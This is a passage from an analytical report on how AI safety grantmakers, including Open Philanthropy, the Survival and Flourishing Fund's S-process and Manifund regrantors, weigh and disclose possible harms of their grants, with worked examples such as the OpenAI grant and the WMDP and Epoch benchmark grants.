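The point about other research groups weakens Hoffman's argument, because one more competitor matters less when there are already many, but it also weakens the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy valued OpenAI partly because so few organisations met its criteria, and Hoffman replied that Open Philanthropy too seemed to regard DeepMind as the only other serious one. He was not reassured about openness either, and thought that if OpenAI's leaders promised both to share AI widely and to withhold anything dangerous, outsiders should distrust both promises.

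The reply about respectability has some later support. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes how concern about AI risk grew from a niche into a mainstream movement after generative AI became popular with the public. It connects that growth with supporters' involvement in leading laboratories and policy discussions. The chapter covers the movement as a whole, so it does not show that this grant had such an effect.

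In 2024 a writer on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety, criticized the people behind the grant. The writer argued that decision-makers who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no stake in deciding well. The writer therefore wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision involving those responsible, and named Karnofsky and Christiano. This assumes that the grant was a terrible decision. The case for an outside review doesn't depend on that assumption, because Karnofsky had close personal ties to people at OpenAI and no one had published a review.

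### Was the grant a mistake?

The grant's effect depends first on what OpenAI would have done without the money. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had looked through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would not have started. The participant thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. In that case, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors. OpenAI's other funders might also have given more without the grant.

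Another participant answered that research at the frontier is unpredictable and that more money buys more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive model. For a laboratory with no other money, a $30 million grant gives a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26.

For a laboratory that already has $200 million, the same grant raises the chance from 86.6 to 90.1 percent. The participant conceded that the effect must be small if OpenAI could draw on much more than $30 million, and Karnofsky had noted in 2016 that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. A former board member of Vicarious thought the analogy was bad anyway because, in their experience, investors had kept funding a pure research laboratory based on smaller milestones.

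The money alone probably changed OpenAI's speed only slightly, but it is harder to say whether even a slight change was worth it. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the grant could be strongly net negative if it sped up the race by as little as 0.001 percent, which is less than an hour over ten years. Someone replied that a speed-up of that size would be well worth it if it made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. The critic thought the real speed-up was probably much larger, and felt intuitively that 0.1 percent, or about four days in ten years, would do more harm than 5 percent more focus would do good. Neither had a way to measure how much a day of delay improves safety.

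A third participant thought the main effect came from people with effective altruist motivations going to work at OpenAI, rather than from money. This person guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. How serious Hoffman's worry about endorsement is depends on how many of them the grant did influence, and nobody in these discussions had an estimate.

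There is equally little evidence about the main benefit. The participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* who had talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The participant was unsure what could legally be shared and said it was hard to establish what difference any board member makes. Another participant thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to alignment over four years. Someone replied that computing power for training AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.06 percent of the 2027 amount. The pledge is also weak evidence of how much computing power the researchers received.

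Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but said this was not the only consideration. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable. He treated the grant as a separate question because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript that forum users quoted garbles his overall verdict on the grant, and one of them concluded he was very uncertain.

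His argument is reasonable, but it depends on two comparisons that outsiders cannot check. One is between OpenAI and the company that would have replaced it, and the other is between OpenAI's board with and without him. The public evidence does not establish whether the grant was a mistake or a good decision.

### Could readers judge it from the page?

Open Philanthropy gave readers of the page some of the facts they needed to judge the grant. It disclosed the awkward personal ties, stated that OpenAI mostly did research to advance AI, and set out what it hoped to gain. Hoffman could write a serious criticism within weeks partly because these facts were public.

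Readers could not tell whether Open Philanthropy had considered that the grant might speed up AI or, if it had, whether it thought the effect was small or thought it was large and accepted it for the sake of a board seat. Open Philanthropy had discussed the grant with AI laboratories and safety organisations, but it did not report whether any of them had objected. What it did write about danger was easy to misread. Years later, one forum user cited the grant page as evidence that Open Philanthropy took seriously the idea of making very powerful AI open source. After another user quoted the passage about distributing AI broadly, the first user decided that the passage might be a polite way of playing the idea down.

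Karnofsky told Patel that every philanthropist sometimes causes harm unintentionally, and that the best they can do is look for risks beforehand and think about how to minimise them. He may well have done this in 2017. His 2023 answer contains most of what the grant page lacked, and a version of it would have fitted into a paragraph: "Our money may help OpenAI move slightly faster. We think this is bad, but OpenAI will build AI with or without us, and we expect the benefits of a seat on its board to outweigh the harm." Readers could then have argued about whether the effect was slight and whether one seat outweighed it.

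## Survival and Flourishing Fund: an allocation procedure and its published tables

The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in detail how it turns its recommenders' opinions into grants, but it publishes very little of those opinions. The recommenders write notes on the applications they evaluate, while the public announcements list amounts without reasons. This section's claims about what is missing from the announcements apply to those for the second half of 2023, for 2024 and for 2025.

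### From valuations to amounts

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to make grant recommendations. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the S stands for "simulation", because participants use an app that shows how the money would be divided before anyone commits to it. SFF (2023) gave the fullest account of the steps when it announced a round with six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

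Each recommender first states how much further money to each applicant would be worth. Let v(r, a, x) be the value that recommender r puts on one more dollar for applicant a, once a has x dollars. Zvi, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, described how recommenders entered these values in 2021, when he was one of six who allocated $9.6 million. They chose the value of the first dollar, F, the point L at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. By default the curve was a straight line:

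v(r, a, x) = F × (1 − x / L).

If an organisation could use up to $1 million, a dollar given after the first $500,000 was worth half as much as the first dollar. Recommenders also put a value on "hold", an imaginary applicant representing money kept for later rounds.

The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to show how much they value passing another dollar through each one. These curves determine each recommender's budget. In 2021, the largest budget was about twice the smallest, excluding money that went to "hold".

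The program then spends the budgets in turns. On r's turn, it finds the applicant with the highest v(r, a, X), where X is the total all recommenders have given that applicant so far. It moves $1,000 from r's budget to that applicant, then does the same for the next recommender until the money runs out.

The recommenders see the simulated result, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves. Their entries become final at the end of the last meeting. The funders can still adjust the amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend.

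### When one recommender expects harm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that this system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund. It described the outcome similarly in 2021.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $150,000, and both value money on hold at 4 units per dollar. One applicant plans a publicity campaign for AI safety. Ana values the first dollar for the campaign at 10, falling in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. She prefers the campaign to "hold" until

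10 × (1 − x / 200,000) = 4, so x = 120,000.

Ben thinks the campaign will turn a political party against AI safety, and that every dollar will do 10 units of harm. If he enters 0, the program puts all his money on hold. It would do the same if it let him enter −10, because on his turns it only looks for the best use of his own budget. Either way, the campaign gets $120,000 from Ana.

This money does 840,000 units of good by Ana's figures, an average of 7 per dollar, and 1,200,000 units of harm by Ben's. A funder who trusted them equally would expect a loss of 180,000 units, so the grant is net-negative as judged beforehand.

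A rule that spent the money according to the average of their curves would treat Ben's objection very differently:

| Rule | Ben enters 0 | Ben enters −10 |
|---|---|---|
| S-process | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Average of the two curves | $40,000 | $0 |

Adding up votes, as the Long-Term Future Fund did for much of its spring 2019 round, would also let a strong objection cancel strong support.

If the funders trusted Ana less and halved her budget to $75,000, all of it would go to the campaign, because she funds that first. They would do better to remove the grant when they make their final adjustments, provided they have heard about Ben's objection.

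After the 2021 round, Zvi proposed that the fund should allow and encourage negative values and make them highly visible to others, so recommenders apparently could not enter them that year. The fund's later announcements do not mention negative values. Zvi (July 2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process had stayed the same since his first round, except for a preliminary evaluation of applications.

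The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) introduced a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year, and about a tenth of the total in 2025. Its recommendations are added to those of the human recommenders, so although a project with many doubters will get little from it, the doubters still can't reduce what an enthusiast gives.

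Zvi looked for a formula that would take objections into account, but found that every one he tried created terrible incentives. Ana's 10 and Ben's −10 have no common unit, and Zvi thought each recommender's numbers were meaningful mostly as a ranking of that person's own preferences. If the fund averaged the numbers, Ben could block a project he mildly disliked by entering −1,000.

One reader of his essay gave a reason to prefer a process that follows enthusiasts. If humanity is currently on course to lose, the reader argued, funders should take bets with more varied outcomes, whereas most group decisions make outcomes less varied. This argument is persuasive when a failed bet does no further harm, but much less so when it can also damage other people's work, as Ben fears the campaign will.

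### What the tables contain

Each row of an announcement lists the organisation, the amount, the charity that will receive the money and a purpose. In 2024 and 2025 the rows also divide the amount among three groups of recommenders, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The purpose is almost always "general support", sometimes followed by the name of a team or project. None of the three announcements includes a reason for a grant or a reservation about one.

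The 2023 table also covers Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran alongside the fund's own round. It includes $404,200 for AI safety litigation and $88,900 for a movement to halt AI development, both of which could provoke political opposition. Each row has a note in place of a purpose, saying that a later Lightspeed announcement would supply one.

The recommendations for MIRI illustrate what readers can learn from the numbers alone. MIRI was to receive $54,000 in 2024 and $1,607,000 in 2025, though most of the 2025 sum depended on it raising matching donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $1,561,000 of that sum to the Freedom Track, which had three recommenders. The Main Track's six recommenders contributed $46,000, and the synthetic mean recommender contributed nothing. So at least one of the three Freedom Track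 recommenders was very keen on MIRI, while most of the other recommenders either were not or preferred to spend their money elsewhere. Readers can't tell whether any of them shared Open Philanthropy's 2016 concern that MIRI put researchers off safety work.

The only sign of disagreement is an asterisk, which marks a grant that a recommender wished to disendorse publicly. Two asterisks mean at least two such recommenders. The 2023 table has none, and the next two have three marked grants between them:

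| Organisation and year | Amount | Marks | Source of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter Cities Institute, 2024 | $119,000 | Two | Freedom Track only |
| Ovelle Bio, 2025 | $667,000 | Two | Main Track and synthetic mean |
| Zig Zag Technology, 2025 | $30,000 | One | Freedom Track only |

An asterisk doesn't show whether the objector expected harm, thought the project useless or disliked the people running it. Every harm in these tables therefore rates as absent on the five-level scale, even in rows with asterisks. Objections may also have little effect on an average. The synthetic mean recommender gave Ovelle Bio $108,000 despite at least two disendorsements. If the objectors could enter nothing lower than zero, their opposition counted the same as indifference.

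The asterisks are still an improvement on an earlier rule, which would have left the grants that somebody considered harmful off the public list. At the start of the 2021 round, any recommender could keep a grant off the list by objecting to it, although the grant would go ahead. Zvi would have felt obliged to object to a grant to one organisation, and to two others if they had received money, because staying silent would have looked like an endorsement. The recommenders unanimously gave up the right to keep grants off the list so that the fund could publish all of them.

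The tables also include "speculation grants", early payments that the fund lets some people make to applicants waiting for the main round. If the early payment is larger than the round's recommendation, the applicant keeps the early payment. A laboratory at the Australian National University had been awarded $480,000 this way before the 2024 recommenders recommended $32,000. They may simply have thought it already had enough money, but if they had discovered a serious harm, the process would not have taken back any of the $480,000.

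### Zvi's account of the 2021 round

In 2021 money was plentiful, and any recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. Applicants therefore needed to persuade only one person that a grant was better than nothing. Zvi compared persuading a recommender to passing a series of filters, one of which was whether the project could backfire. Recommenders accepted some risk from a project that looked important. With a cheap project of modest value, they often reasoned that it probably wouldn't do much good but was very unlikely to do harm, so they might as well fund it.

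Zvi's advice on how to get money from the process included avoiding "salient potential harms". He offered this as a description of what worked, not as a way to do more good. An applicant can make a harm less salient either by reducing it or by not drawing attention to it.

Recommenders acted on concerns about harm by persuading one another, which the algorithm could not do. Several organisations had early supporters whose colleagues thought the projects harmful, and many of these organisations received no funding. Zvi did not name them. The group also discussed capabilities externalities. It agreed to treat science and economic growth as good, with some discount for the chance that they would hasten advanced AI. Everyone regarded work that specifically sped up such AI as quite bad. This agreement would not be visible in a table of amounts.

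Zvi explained his thinking about harm most fully in his entry on Ought, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. Ought was using GPT-3, an early language model, to help people do research. He feared that the tool would speed up the routine parts of science but not the hard thinking, which would give an advantage to people who publish papers for show. He also expected the tool's mistakes to be nearly impossible to trace. Colleagues who knew Ought's staff trusted them to watch for bad effects, and he learned that the work was partly a test of a theory about alignment. He came to expect more good than harm and stopped trying to dissuade the others, though he would not have been surprised to learn later that Ought was net harmful. Open Philanthropy's 2018 page on Ought did not mention this kind of "argued" harm.

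Zvi was more hostile to AIObjectives@Foresight, which received money in the round. In the comments he wrote that its founders wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce their own politics. Because the accusation was public, a co-founder could contest it, answering that the group was trying hard not to have a political agenda. The co-founder later conceded that the group's first public statements had probably over-emphasised one part of its thinking. Zvi replied that if the group had no agenda, its communications were highly misleading.

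But Zvi named the project only because it had been funded. He left out the names of several unfunded organisations he thought harmful, because even critical attention helps a charity. A reader objected that other donors then couldn't benefit from his doubts. Zvi's policy is reasonable for a small, unknown project, but it protects donors less well when an organisation is applying to several funders at once.

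He also thought the group took too narrow a view of harm. The recommenders mostly asked whether an organisation would do something bad with the money. Zvi also worried about rewarding work that only looks useful, since funders tend to get more of whatever they pay for. He feared that very large grants would push organisations to expand too fast and attract people who mainly wanted money, much as Habryka had feared for MIRI. The recommenders told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon, but Zvi did not know whether this would help.

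Recommenders could also be tempted to misstate their preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben both like a research group, and Ana prefers it to the campaign. If Ben understates how much he values the group, the program takes more of the group's funding from Ana, leaving her less for the campaign. Zvi found this especially tempting when a colleague was considering something Zvi thought harmful. He tried to report his views honestly anyway, and he believed the others did too.

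### The 2026 round

By 2026 there was no longer a shortage of good projects, and Zvi would happily have directed far more money than the round had. The main constraint was now time, since the fund had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 in 2025, and told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work.

Zach, one of the recommenders, published a harsh review called *SFF is very suboptimal*. He thought he had not read any application in full, because they were so long, and wrote that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Some recommenders also drew curves that did not match their opinions. One experienced colleague's entries implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them after Zach disagreed. Ethan, who runs the organisation behind the process, replied that recommenders had to skim every proposal but needed to form opinions on only 50.

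Zach's complaint was that the fund wasted money and effort, not that it financed harmful projects, but two of his points also bear on harm. He said recommenders usually lack the information that professional grantmakers have about an organisation, and he suspected the fund was not set up to deal with adverse selection, in which a funder attracts applicants that better-informed funders have turned down. If those funders had refused because they expected harm, a recommender short of time might not find out. The other recommenders could not outvote the mistake, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get an applicant funded.

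Zach also mentioned new policies meant to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. He did not explain the limit, and fear of political backlash is only one of several possible reasons for it. Another recommender from the round endorsed his criticisms and hoped to write about the process too. The fund had suggested that this person wait until it settled a policy in September before discussing the issue that concerned them most.

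### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform extends the procedure to many funders, who can join or leave at any time. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that funders and evaluators each rank their preferred uses of money. Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to the sums they are giving away. Suppose one funder is giving away $1 million and would support a project up to $100,000, while another is giving away $3 million and would support it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 one to three, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the first contributes $25,000 and the second $125,000.

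A participant who thinks the project is harmful contributes nothing but cannot stop it, because the platform, Habryka wrote, has no mechanism for blocking other people's grants. He wants funders with very different views to cooperate where they agree and criticise one another where they don't. The platform's staff can refuse to handle a payment, but funders can send the money themselves.

Objectors therefore depend on persuasion even more than in the older fund. But Habryka has dropped the requirement to attend meetings, so an evaluator may take part without ever talking to the others, though he expects funders to trust such an evaluator less. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them. They earn nothing directly for talking a colleague out of a harmful grant, though good criticism might still increase their earnings if funders notice it and defer more to them.

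Applicants must answer four questions, which cover what they are working on, what they would do with the funding, who is involved, and logistics. None of the questions is about harm the project might cause. Evaluators can ask about this themselves, and they can also recommend organisations that never applied.

The platform strongly encourages evaluators to explain their rankings but does not require it. All participating funders and evaluators can see the rankings by default, but each evaluator decides which of them can read a written assessment. Habryka expects more evaluators to restrict access as the number of funders grows. A funder who plans to give away $50,000 may therefore be able to read a frank warning about a project, while a researcher whose work the project could damage cannot. Recommendations are due by about October 22, 2026, according to the launch post, which does not mention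 publishing the assessments more widely. Zvi, who agreed to be an evaluator in the first round and was planning a new edition of his public guide for donors, may still make some of the reasoning public.

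## Manifund: public comments with a field for reservations

Regrantors on Manifund usually explain why they funded a project in a comment on its public page. The comment form used to have a field for reservations. In 2025 Manifund claimed to publish more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives much larger sums, publishes the amounts but almost no reasons.

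According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026. The grants totaled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was about 31 times that total.

The counts of reservations in this section come from eight complete comments by regrantors, on seven AI safety projects, and from the opening lines of 19 others. Eight comments are too few to show how often regrantors think about harm, but some of them are about projects where harm was an obvious topic.

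### From proposal to payment

Every grant starts with a project page. The applicant can write it, or a regrantor can do so on the recipient's behalf, according to Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund. The form has questions about the project's goals, budget, team, other funding and what could go wrong.

In July 2023, Manifund asked applicants, "How could this project be actively harmful?" Holly Elmore answered this question when she applied for $85,000 to organise a popular campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. Later applicants had to answer a different question: "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?"

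The first question is about downside risk and the second is about failure. An applicant can answer the second fully without mentioning harm, because a project can do harm by succeeding. Forethought, which researches how to prepare for superintelligent AI, gave Manifund four likely causes of failure: making mistakes in its research, failing to get its ideas acted on, failing to attract the best people, and being too slow. It did not mention that its ideas might make matters worse if people acted on them, though mistaken research could have that result.

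A regrantor who liked a proposal then filled in a comment under four headings: main points in favour of the grant, main reservations, process for deciding the amount, and conflicts of interest. The last heading covered romantic, professional, financial, housemate or family ties to the recipient, but not ties to AI developers, which could affect how a regrantor judges the risk of speeding up AI. Manifund lists Evan Hubinger as a researcher at Anthropic and Neel Nanda as a team leader at Google DeepMind.

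Manifund's staff then approve or veto the grant. Manifund reserves the right to veto "for any reason", but it expects to defer to regrantors often and says the check is meant to ensure that grants are eligible. Manifold for Charity asks whether the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission and values. Grantees must agree not to intervene in election campaigns and, in almost all cases, not to try to influence legislation. Staff apply a stricter standard if the regrantor is involved in the project, and they generally do not let regrantors pay their own salaries. A project that staff expected to do more harm than good would presumably fail the public-benefit test, so the veto could stop a harmful grant, though that isn't its main use.

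Staff approvals tend to be short. Lo and Barez (2024) asked for about $40,000 in *Evaluating the effectiveness of unlearning techniques*, and Hubinger recommended $20,000. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, wrote that its policy was to extend "significant trust" to regrantors in their areas of expertise. He also recalled that Hubinger had recommended Fazl Barez's earlier project, a safety lab at Oxford, but withdrew the recommendation because he lacked time to look into it further. Manifund therefore did not need to use its veto on that project.

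On Manifund, the decision to fund rests mostly with one person, the regrantor. A colleague who is worried about a grant has no vote and can only post a critical comment, which the regrantor or the staff may not read. A commenter on *Announcing Manifund Regrants* who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund preferred that fund's practice of averaging votes. They also suggested that regrantors lead small teams, and that a full-time investigator gather information for all of them.

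### Reservations in eight comments

| Regrantor and project | Failure | Better use of the money | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, an independent researcher | Little of value without mentoring | | |
| Ryan Kidd, PIBBSS | Drift towards mainstream research; doubts about how it selects applicants | It already has a large budget | |
| Dan Hendrycks, dataset of hazardous knowledge | Complex work on a short schedule | | |
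| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Epoch AI benchmark | The pilot might not work | Epoch has other funding | |
| Adam Gleave, SaferAI | Strain on inexperienced managers | He had not searched widely for alternatives | |
| Neel Nanda, AI 2027 team | Too little policy experience | | |
| Austin Chen, AI 2027 team | | Communicators might be worth more than extra researchers | |
| A regrantor whose name is missing from the copy consulted, Epoch AI | Its work may not reach decision-makers | | More people and companies racing to build AI |

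Seven of the eight comments contain a reservation about failure, four about a better use of the money, and one about harm.

Hubinger's Manifund comment on a grant to Lawrence, a researcher who wanted to work on alignment independently, is typical. He wrote that independent work without mentoring did not have a good record. He thought the grant might not achieve much beyond helping Lawrence keep learning, but he would have funded the full amount if his budget had not been running out. He did not discuss what Lawrence would otherwise have been doing, although at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 he had worried about the work Aryeh Englander would leave undone during a PhD.

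Kidd wrote at greater length in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. PIBBSS brings academics from other fields into AI safety, often for basic research that will probably lead nowhere but could matter a lot if current approaches fail. Kidd co-directs MATS, a larger training programme that places people with established mentors, and he valued PIBBSS because it took chances that MATS did not. He was concerned that PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream research on the inner workings of AI models. He was also not sure that it chose applicants as well as it could, and he thought his money would make less difference to PIBBSS than to a smaller organisation. He gave $25,000, the least the project could accept, so that other donors would have time to consider it.

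Several people from PIBBSS answered Kidd. Its co-founder Nora, who had stepped down as leader that June, said she had not been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years and had concluded that theorists needed to test their ideas on real systems sooner. A mentor argued that 10 to 20 percent of participants should do experimental work, because the theorists learned from them. The leader of that year's fellowship agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should say more about how it selected people, and another reply described the stages of selection. Kidd's doubts were about usefulness, but doubts about harm could have drawn similar replies.

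Regrantors may reasonably have left out harm because a field for "main" reservations suggests listing the most likely problems, and most small grants are far more likely to fail than to cause harm. This explanation is less convincing when the project itself involves something dangerous.

### A dataset of hazardous knowledge

In late 2023 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended a project to remove dangerous knowledge from AI models. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* describes the plan. Researchers would first build a set of questions to measure how much a model knew about cyberattacks and about biological, chemical and other weapons. They would then develop "unlearning" techniques, which alter a trained model to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. The money would pay consultants and contractors to write the questions.

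Such a dataset could itself spread dangerous information. To address this, the project description limits the questions to precursors, meaning knowledge that somebody needs before doing something dangerous but that is not dangerous alone. Its example is reverse genetics, a set of laboratory methods that biologists also use for harmless work. This is a sensible precaution, though experts who pick out the precursors that matter most to an attacker are also telling attackers what to study. A sceptical reader would want to know how much that adds to what textbooks already offer.

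Hendrycks's comment does not mention the problem. His only reservation was that the project had many moving parts and needed good execution on a short schedule. The passage on risks in the project description is also about the project failing, because consultants might write general biology and chemistry questions that would be no use for unlearning. On the five-level scale, the harm is argued in the description and absent from the regrantor's comment.

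Manifund paid $190,000 of the $280,000 requested. Rachel Weinberg, who approved the grant, explained that this was all that remained in the regrantors' common pot, so the cut had nothing to do with danger.

The researchers published their dataset of 3,668 multiple-choice questions the following March. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives a good reason for making it public. Governments and leading AI companies were developing tests for hazardous abilities, but those tests were private and covered only a few kinds of misuse. Outside researchers could therefore do little to reduce the danger, and another secret dataset would not have helped them.

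Unlearning could also give false reassurance if developers release a model believing that dangerous knowledge is gone when someone can still bring it back. Lo and Barez had reason to suspect this. In an earlier paper, they had removed concepts from language models by pruning, which deletes some of a model's artificial neurons, and found that the models could quickly relearn them. Their Manifund project was to test whether other unlearning techniques had the same weakness. Manifund's regrantors had paid for work on unlearning, and later paid for this check on whether it lasts. Funding the check was a better response to false reassurance than mentioning the risk in a comment would have been, but it was probably not planned, since different regrantors recommended the two grants.

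### A moratorium and other public campaigns

Elmore proposed building a base of ordinary voters who supported a pause in AI development, much as environmental groups have done for their cause. In response to the older question about harm, she discussed several ways this could backfire.

The most technical concern was "hardware overhang". Suppose a moratorium stops developers from using more computing power but not from finding better algorithms. When it ends, they can combine several years of better algorithms with much more computing power, and AI may improve faster than society can respond. Elmore took this seriously, but answered that researchers were not on track to solve alignment without more time, and that limits on algorithms would become easier to imagine once the idea of a moratorium was familiar.

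She also considered whether extreme demands would damage moderate ones, but thought that in social change, a group making a strong demand makes milder proposals look reasonable. Finally, she discussed the worry that people who start thinking about public relations stop thinking honestly. She believed that "pause until it's safe" was simple enough to present honestly, but conceded that bringing AI risk into politics might still have "many toxic effects". She did not say what those effects were or how she would limit them.

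No regrantor's comment in the table covers as many harms. An applicant has a reason to choose objections she can answer. Elmore's reply about extreme demands rests on a theory of politics that a critic could dispute, but the reply at least lets the critic identify the point of disagreement.

Lobbying rules were a more immediate obstacle. In a comment on her own proposal, Elmore (2023) worried that it was out of scope for Manifund because it involved political advocacy. She had already rewritten it to include only activities that a charity could fund. She also argued that AI safety groups were too dependent on the goodwill of AI companies, and said several people had told her they were afraid to do things the companies disliked. She thought public pressure would strengthen those groups' position. A harmless campaign and a damaging one would get the same result from an eligibility check if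 both involved the same amount of lobbying.

Regrantors have since funded other attempts to reach the public. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they gave $10,000 to a "targeted persuasion campaign" for an AI treaty between the United States and China, about $11,000 to a TikTok channel meant to reach ten million people, and $100,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI. Manifund quotes the openings of two comments on the film. Gavin Leech vouched for the film-makers' skill and low costs, and Chen praised the director's earlier work. Neither opening mentions a political reaction, though the rest of the comments might.

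The AI 2027 team published a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, Vollmer (2025) reported that the website had already drawn about a million visitors. Nanda and Chen each gave $5,000. Nanda found the scenario "scarily plausible" although it ran substantially faster than he predicted. Neither discussed how a wrong forecast would affect the field's credibility, or whether a vivid story about a race would encourage one. The team had thought about the credibility problem, at least in part, and was considering another ending with a slower timeline to show readers that it was not confident AI would advance so quickly.

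### The Epoch AI benchmark

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress, asked for money to pilot a new benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Aschenbrenner gave it $200,000. The public description on Manifund is only a few sentences long. It says the benchmark would help track and predict progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and the money would pay for access to AI models, data labellers, a software engineer and part of some researchers' salaries. Epoch offered Manifund more detail on request.

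Chen wrote that Epoch kept some details confidential because it did not want anyone to scoop its work. He found this reasonable, though the description was sparser than Manifund would have liked, and he expected Epoch to say more once it released the benchmark, perhaps that summer. He added that Manifund would have been happy to give Epoch unrestricted money anyway, so he was relying largely on Epoch's reputation and Aschenbrenner's judgement. Manifund normally refers grants that cannot be made public to other funders, but it accepted this partly confidential one.

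In support of the grant, Aschenbrenner argued that policymakers need credible forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and especially of when AI will be able to do AI research. He argued that a good benchmark can provide evidence for these forecasts and so prompt governments to act in time. He praised Epoch's earlier work, including FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. His reservations were that a pilot might not work and that Epoch had other funding, though not for this effort. He had reviewed a confidential budget and declared no conflicts of interest.

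In 2025 Manifund published a criticism of the Epoch grant. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* reviewed three grants that he thought were great and three, including Epoch's, that seemed less suited to the programme. He had recently joined Manifund and described the post as low-confidence "hot takes". The first three of his four objections to the Epoch grant were about openness and the best use of money. He argued that the public description gave other funders too little information, that $200,000 from one regrantor was a lot for a programme meant to start small projects, and that Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

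His fourth objection was that the benchmark might have accelerated AI capabilities. Developers had begun to improve their models' reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem. This requires difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, which a good benchmark provides. Developers can train on the benchmark directly if they have access, copy its style to write more problems, or use its scores to find out which methods work best.

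Richardson's evidence was FrontierMath, which OpenAI had commissioned. OpenAI had sole access to the problems, except for a set that Epoch held back. He inferred that OpenAI expected it to bring faster progress or publicity. The held-back set lets Epoch check whether a high score comes from real skill or from having seen the answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from learning from the other problems. OpenAI's access also upset people outside Manifund. One participant in an online discussion said that Epoch had never presented FrontierMath as a safety project, but that some contributors who cared about safety would have refused to help if they had known about that access.

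This is suggestive evidence about FrontierMath and much weaker evidence about the benchmark that Aschenbrenner funded. Richardson acknowledged that he did not know who would own the new benchmark or whether it would speed anything up, which he blamed on the lack of transparency. He also noted that people disagree about whether advancing AI capabilities is bad for the world, and wanted to give that disagreement some weight. He himself thought that advancing capabilities makes a global catastrophe more likely, so he was more pessimistic about the grant, though he did not call it net-negative.

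Knowing who had access to the problems would settle much of the argument. If Epoch kept them private and published only the scores, policymakers would get nearly all the benefit Aschenbrenner described and developers would get little to train on. If one developer had the problems, the danger would be much greater. Aschenbrenner could have required Epoch to keep the problems private as a condition of the grant without revealing anything a competitor could use, and that would have counted as "acted on". Neither he nor Chen reported such a condition. His comment praised FrontierMath and did not mention faster AI progress, so that harm is argued only in the later review.

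Another regrantor, who gave Epoch a token donation for its general work, did discuss harm in advance. In a comment on Manifund, the regrantor praised Epoch for keeping governments, businesses and others well informed, then asked whether the same information might make AI more dangerous by persuading more people that AI is important enough to race for, or by showing companies that they are losing and must hurry. The regrantor guessed that neither effect was large, since most people who mattered already thought AI was a big deal, and AI companies knew more about the state of the race than Epoch could tell them. Better information might also calm a leader who wrongly feared falling behind. The regrantor compared this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

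These are sensible arguments, and the regrantor admitted to having no special expertise. But they concern what people learn from Epoch's publications and don't address Richardson's point about training models on a benchmark. The fuller discussion also accompanies the token sum, while a donor worried about harm would want it attached to the $200,000.

In notes he added to Richardson's review, Chen stressed that Manifund was not calling the three less suitable grants bad, only poor examples of what regranting could do better than other methods. Manifund had in fact invited Tamay, apparently of Epoch, to become a regrantor. Chen noted that each of the three grants was large, went to an established organisation with plenty of money, and came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. These are useful warnings about wasted opportunities, but a regrantor who follows all of them could still fund a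 small, new project that speeds up AI.

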